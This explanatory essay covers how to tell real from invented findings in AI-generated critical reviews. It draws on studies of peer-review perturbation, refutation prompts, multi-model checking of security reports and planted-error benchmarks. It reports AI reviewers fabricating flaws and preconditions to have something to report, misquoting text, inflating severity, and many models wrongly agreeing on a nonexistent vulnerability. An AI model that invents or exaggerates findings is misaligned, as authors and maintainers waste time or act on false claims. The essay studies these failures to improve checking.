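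Even without the claim of error, the criticism led GPT-4 Turbo to correct 56% of its wrong answers. It corrected 90% in the main experiment, where the prompt included that claim and the criticism drew on the test's own explanations. Someone passing a review to a model might therefore include the reasons but leave out the claim of error, accepting that the model will miss some real errors.

These results don't show that a model can safely ignore invented findings. The critics in this experiment looked for specific weaknesses in causal reasoning, such as a possible common cause the answer overlooked. A hostile reviewer that misquotes the text or raises 23 objections may be more persuasive.

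### When a hostile review passes for a thorough one

An editor may also act on a review when weighing all the reviews of a paper. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in this role. The study used 508 papers accepted by the ICLR conference, along with the human reviews and the authors' replies, and altered the reviews in three ways. GPT-4o saw the full paper each time and scored it from 1 to 10. The ranges in the table come from three versions of its prompt.

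| Change to the reviews | Change in average score | Change in share of papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive and sarcastic tone | +0.08 to +0.18 | down 1 to 5 points |
| Three false criticisms added to each review | +0.06 to +0.42 | down 1 to 6 points |
| Favourable verdicts changed to "strong reject" | −1.65 to about 0 | up 33 to 46 points |

One of the false criticisms was that the authors had run no experiments. GPT-4o could have checked the false criticisms against the paper, and its prompt included an instruction to be cautious about reviewers' claims that contradicted the paper. If it had ignored the false criticisms, the scores would have stayed the same, but they rose slightly.

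Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o misclassified hostile or false reviews as thorough, but they didn't measure this. The explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o's scores also rose when the researchers left the reviews unchanged and damaged the papers instead, by adding typing errors or removing details of the methods.

The researchers offer another possible explanation, that models prefer text they wrote themselves. GPT-4o wrote the hostile passages, the false criticisms and the damaged versions of the papers, while a simple text replacement changed the verdicts. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave higher scores after the false criticisms, so this preference probably doesn't fully explain the results. Hostile tone lowered the average score Gemini gave under two prompts and raised it slightly under the third.

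The verdicts had a much larger effect, and it is easier to interpret. An editor should take a recommendation to reject seriously, so some increase in rejections is reasonable. But the rest of each review was still largely favourable, and GPT-4o gave the new verdicts great weight even though nothing in the text supported them. Under one prompt, the share of papers it rejected rose by 46 percentage points while its average score barely changed.

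A review written to reach a required conclusion contains this kind of verdict. If someone passes the review to another model without mentioning that the conclusion was required, that model may give the rejection more weight than any of the objections, true or invented.

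## How to separate real findings from invented ones

A user can stop an invented finding at four steps: when the reviewer selects what to report, when it supplies evidence, when a separate checker tests the claim, and when the author decides whether to act on it. Researchers have measured the later steps better than the first.

### Asking for a counterexample

In a refutation assignment, the reviewer looks for a counterexample to a particular claim, meaning a specific case that shows the claim is wrong. This defines what would count as a flaw, whereas an instruction to be harsher only makes the reviewer readier to object. For the library's notice, the assignment might read: "Sentence 4 says that the club improved the children's reading. Describe a situation in which sentences 1 to 3 are true and sentence 4 is false. If you can't, answer 'no defect found' and say what you tried."

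The reviewer can answer that keen readers joined the club and would have scored higher anyway. Misquoting sentence 2 wouldn't help it, and it doesn't have to find a second or third fault. But it will probably overlook flaws outside the named claim, such as the missing year, so a long document needs several assignments.

Nobody seems to have compared such assignments with general hostile prompts, but some indirect evidence favours them. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, cite an experiment by Liu and Shah in which models such as GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked specifically for errors. GPT-4o's frequent refusals in Zhang and colleagues' legal experiment suggest that permission to find nothing also helps some models.

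A bare "no defect found" can also mean the review failed. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) describes a similar failure in ordinary software. A developer's program scanned each code change for passwords and confidential names before saving it. When one component could not start, the scanner received an empty list of forbidden patterns, found no matches, and let the change through. The repaired scanner blocks every change unless it receives an explicit signal that the check has finished.

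A model that could not open part of a document may report no problems there. Users can ask it to list what it examined, but its answer can be wrong, as NR found with the book glossary. A better test is to plant one obvious error in a copy of the work. If the model misses it, the lack of reported problems elsewhere is only weak evidence that the rest is sound.

### Evidence that a reader can test

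The evidence a reviewer should supply depends on the kind of weakness it reports.

| Reported weakness | Evidence to ask for | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The work says something false | The exact words | Search the work for them, then check the fact |
| The work leaves something out | The places and terms the reviewer searched | Search the rest of the work, including appendices |
| A program fails | An input, the expected result and the actual result | Run the program on that input |
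| A conclusion does not follow | A case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false | Check that the case fits every premise |

A model asked to quote the work may still misquote it, as the system in *Tree-of-Concerns* often did. A simple text search catches a false quotation but not a reasoning error.

A strict rule about quotations would also exclude some good objections. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) contains 168 criticisms from human reviews of rejected machine-learning papers, each disputing something the paper claimed. For 48 of them, the experts could not identify the specific claim in dispute. Objections that something is missing are even harder to tie to a passage, and the researchers left most of these out.

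A demonstration of a flaw in a program should cover the whole claim. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, an article by a software developer, warns that AI invents preconditions to have something to report. A made-up example is a report that an attacker who already controls a server can use a certain program to read its files. The attack works, but the attacker could already read those files without the program. The developer sees invented preconditions most often when someone explicitly asks for vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. He or she advises asking for a demonstration of the entire attack under realistic conditions.

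A test that seems to confirm a finding can itself be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a test program that was meant to detect a leak in an encryption library but instead detected its own calculation. Running the same test on a case that should pass helps catch such mistakes.

Bad evidence doesn't prove that a finding is false, as GiveWell's concern about piped water showed. An author can mark a badly supported finding as unresolved and decide whether it matters enough to investigate.

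### A checker that sees only the claim

A second model may accept a false finding because the critic explains it well. In the first round of *Refute-or-Promote*, two models therefore try to refute each reported bug without seeing the argument for it, while a third argues that the bug is real. A reported bug passes the round if neither refuter finds a reason in the code to reject it and the third model's case is plausible. Later rounds add more refuters, a practical test and a model from another company.

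Over 31 days, this process rejected about 135 of roughly 171 reported security flaws, or 79%. In the two projects that used the final version of the rules, it rejected 25 of 30. It also lowered the severity rating in eight of the nine cases where the project recorded the change, so inflated severity ratings were probably common. Four of the surviving flaws received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for security vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that they were real.

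The 79% is a rejection rate and doesn't show how accurate the checkers were. A model ordered to refute findings may reject real ones for the same reason that a hostile reviewer objects to sound work. In at least one case, the checkers unanimously rejected a real flaw, in the colour-management library lcms2, because triggering it seemed to require 174 megabytes of data. The finding survived only because a human overrode the checkers and another model found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger.

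Models can also agree on a flaw that does not exist. In a project on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, ten models assigned to check one reported flaw all confirmed it. The supposed attack relied on sending altered messages and watching for differences in the library's responses. The models assumed that any message with valid padding (the filler around the encrypted key) would yield the real key, but only the original message does. An altered message with valid padding yields a wrong key, which fails a later check, so the library's response looks the same as it does for invalid padding.

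A fresh copy of the model then compiled the library and ran three tests. The two that used wrong keys returned identical values, so the attack could not work. None of the more than 80 models that had taken part in the project had run this test. A practical test became compulsory afterwards.

Using a model from another company helped slightly. It eliminated about five false reports that had survived the earlier rounds, and found mistakes in three of 19 proposed repairs that models from the first company had approved. One person ran the whole project and changed the rules along the way, without testing the effect of removing a step, so the results can't show how much each safeguard contributed.

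### Running code and accepting only supported objections

The data-cleaning study by Parmar and colleagues measured two of these safeguards more directly. In one version, the critic could write and run short programs on the data, so it could check whether a column existed instead of guessing. In another, the generator also had to ignore any objection that did not cite specific evidence from the data. The table shows how much the score changed in each version compared with using no critic.

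| Critic | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the table only | −7.0 points | −11.4 points |
| Can also run code | +0.3 | +2.4 |
| Can run code, and the generator requires evidence | +5.3 | not reported |

For Claude, the loss of 7.0 points and the gain of 5.3 were both statistically significant. Running code removed the loss but did not produce a clear gain by itself.

The evidence rule was less effective without code. It reduced the share of objections that the generator accepted from 95.3% to 60.3%, and the plans shrank from 13.3 steps to 9.4, slightly shorter than those written without a critic. But no combination without code scored significantly higher than the generator working alone, though the best improved the score by 2.7 points.

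Accepting fewer objections helps only if the generator rejects false ones more often than true ones. Parmar and colleagues think the evidence rule had this effect, which would explain the gain.

The result is less general than the score makes it look, because the score depends on whether columns exist, which a single line of code can check. The gain therefore doesn't show that the plans cleaned the data better. A critic of an essay has no equivalent check beyond a simple text search.

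The study also doesn't establish that a separate critic is essential, although Parmar and colleagues say it does. Claude gained nothing from running code to check its own plans, but they gave the evidence rule only to the separate critic. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same rule.

### From 29 reported defects to five

An author can apply the same standard without an automated system. The developer of the scanner for code changes asked a panel of AI agents to prove the work wrong, and the panel reported 29 possible defects. Separate checks confirmed five exploitable holes in the software that protected the developer's projects. The developer and AI agents had missed all five during months of ordinary review.

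The confirmed problems involved inputs anyone could try, such as a filename with a quotation mark, a renamed file, and an invalid pattern in the list of exceptions. According to *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block*, the developer wrote tests for all five holes to make sure they stayed closed.

The developer doesn't break down the other 24 reports. The checks showed that some described plausible defects that did not exist. Others may have been real but harmless, or impossible to settle. Five of the 29 reports were confirmed as holes, so precision was at least 17%, and higher if some of the others were real. There was no neutral review for comparison, so it is also unclear whether the panel would have found these holes without being told to refute.

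The developer advises pairing each forbidden input with a similar legitimate one that the scanner must allow, because otherwise a scanner could pass every test by blocking everything. Frequent false alarms can also weaken the protection, because people tend to bypass a safeguard that produces them.

### Measuring a reviewer's error rates

A user can test a reviewer by giving it some passages with planted errors and others known to be sound. The hit rate is the share of planted errors it finds, and the false alarm rate is how often it reports errors in the sound passages. A hit should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted error.

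Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and objects to six of 20 sound passages. Its hit rate is 75% and its false alarm rate is 30%. If one in ten passages in a real draft is flawed, the reviewer will produce on average 7.5 real findings and 27 false ones per 100 passages, a precision of 22%. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 sound passages tested, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%.

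Xi and colleagues took papers accepted by a machine-learning conference and had models insert errors that undermine a main claim, producing 713 flawed papers. The reviewing model then listed the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5, the best of five models from 2025, included the right passage in its top three for 19.2% of papers and in its top ten for 39.1%.

These scores count only hits on the planted error. Each paper has one, so at least nine passages in a list of ten point to something else. Some of those may contain genuine mistakes by the original authors, but the scores don't distinguish them from false alarms.

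Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers, one at a time. They also mapped how each paper's claims and evidence depend on one another, to separate contradictions of main claims from those of minor details. Their best system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected main claims, but fewer of the minor ones. They counted a contradiction as found if any of four reviews mentioned it.

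The same system did much worse on papers that had been withdrawn because of an error. It identified the stated error in 16% of these papers, or 26% under a looser standard. Planted errors may be easier to spot. Human raters checked 50 of the planted passages and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding text. The withdrawn papers also came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers, and some withdrawal notes were vague. A high score on planted errors is therefore a poor guarantee that a reviewer will find natural ones.

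Teo and colleagues also used unmodified papers, but only to test the model that judged whether a review had mentioned the contradiction. They did not use them to measure how often the reviewing systems raised false alarms.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides correct solutions that experts have checked alongside flawed ones with the errors marked, a combination missing from both tests. The questions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Its tests measure whether a model can tell correct solutions from flawed ones and, separately, whether it can identify the error.

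The programming questions show why both tests matter. GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict on each of 648 programs, but human programmers found problems in 323 of the arguments. A score based only on verdicts would have counted all 648 as successes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models probably argue better, but the reason for checking the explanation still applies.

### Limits of automatic checking

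Automatic checkers need testing too, because they can miss invented findings or reject real ones. *TADDLE*, a tool for detecting poor AI-written peer reviews, combines several specialised checks, including one that compares a review's claims with the paper. A model trained on experts' labels then classifies the review as deficient or not. The tool classified 90% of 90 test reviews correctly. Judging by the published figures, it caught about 21 of the 28 deficient reviews and wrongly flagged about two of the other 62.

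The system needed a trained model to tell deficient reviews from acceptable ones. With an untrained model giving the verdict, it caught 26 of the 28 deficient reviews but also flagged about 53 of the 62 acceptable ones. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a review is flawed may get similarly frequent false alarms.

*TADDLE* was much worse at identifying what was wrong with a review, with an F1 score of 0.48 out of 1 for naming the type of defect. It also evaluates the review as a whole, while an author needs to know which findings to discard. Ryu and colleagues come closer to meeting that need by judging each reported weakness separately.

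The test was small, and the method's advantage over a much simpler text classifier was not statistically significant. The reviews came from a model that was told to play various good and bad reviewers, such as one who misreads graphs. Mistakes in ordinary AI reviews may be less obvious.

Ou and colleagues tested the more basic skill of identifying which claim a criticism disputes. All four models they tested, including GPT-4o and o1, agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other. When the models wrote their own criticisms of claims that human reviewers had disputed, more than 80% of the criticisms raised a different issue from the human reviewer's. A different issue can still be valid, but many of the criticisms were generic, and in some the model wrongly denied that the paper discussed the claim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

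The experts often disagreed about whether a criticism was well founded. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored either 0.13 or 0.18, because the paper's text and table give different figures. The estimate is rough, since the trial had only five experts and five reviews. Still, researchers can't expect to settle questions with an automatic checker when experts barely agree on them, because they have no reliable answers to compare its results with.

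### When checking pays for itself

Checking findings takes time, so even a review with some real findings may not be worth having. Suppose each check takes t minutes, and finding a real flaw saves v minutes of later work. If a review has N findings and a precision of p, checking them all costs N · t minutes and saves N · p · v. The review pays when

p > t / v

If each check takes six minutes and each real flaw found saves 60 minutes, checking is worth the time only when precision exceeds 10%. Checking 20 findings takes two hours, and it saves one hour at 5% precision or six hours at 30%.

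A review can be worth checking overall even when its later findings are not. Suppose that four of a review's first five findings are real, but each of the remaining ten has only a one in 20 chance of being real. The expected precision is 30%, which is high enough to make the review as a whole worth checking. But checking the last ten findings takes an hour and saves only half an hour on average, so the author should stop after the first five.

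In GiveWell's review, researchers spent about an hour of sorting for each criticism that was new to them, before any closer investigation.

The person who asks for a hostile review may not be the one who checks it. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, closed their reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share they could confirm below 5%. If each check took six minutes, the maintainers, not the people sending the reports, would spend more than two hours checking for every report they confirmed.

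Difficult subjects also raise the required precision, because each finding takes longer to check. The clinicians who checked medical answers for Recchia and colleagues took a median of 29 minutes per question. At that speed, if finding a real flaw is worth an hour of checking, nearly half the findings must be real to justify checking them all.

### When the reader cannot check

The simple rule assumes that a check always gives the right answer. If a reader accepts a false finding and acts on it, the damage has to count as well. Call that damage h minutes, and let a and b be the shares of real and false findings that the reader accepts. The review then pays when

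p > (t + b · h) / (a · v + b · h)

The next table assumes that a real flaw is worth 60 minutes and that acting on a false finding costs 60.

| Reader | Real findings accepted | False findings accepted | Minutes per check | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges correctly | 100% | 0% | 6 | 10% |
| Usually judges correctly | 90% | 20% | 6 | 27% |
| Accepts everything without checking | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
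| Studies each finding, then guesses | 50% | 50% | 6 | 60% |

A reader who can't tell real findings from false ones does worse by studying them than by accepting them all, because studying them takes time and doesn't help. At least 82% of the criticisms from the careful AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study were correct, so those reviewers would meet all four requirements. A hostile review of a polished contract might not, and a false correction to a contract could waste far more than an hour. If it wasted four hours, a reader who accepted everything would need 80% of the findings to be correct.

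A reader who cannot tell which findings are real also cannot estimate the review's precision, the share of its findings that are real, because someone has to judge the findings first. Tests on work that experts have already checked can help, but the results may not carry over to a different subject or a better draft.

Professional training is not always enough to tell real findings from invented ones. Two clinicians independently answered each of Recchia and colleagues' 319 medical questions and could look things up online. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer. Some of those official answers may have been wrong, or may have reflected differences between American and British practice, so the researchers excluded these questions from their results.

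A reader without the relevant knowledge can still check some findings by searching for a quotation, looking for a supposedly missing section or running a supplied test. For example, anyone can check whether a contract lacks a termination clause, but a reader needs a lawyer to check a claim that the clause is unenforceable. A second model's agreement is a poor substitute for the lawyer's judgment.
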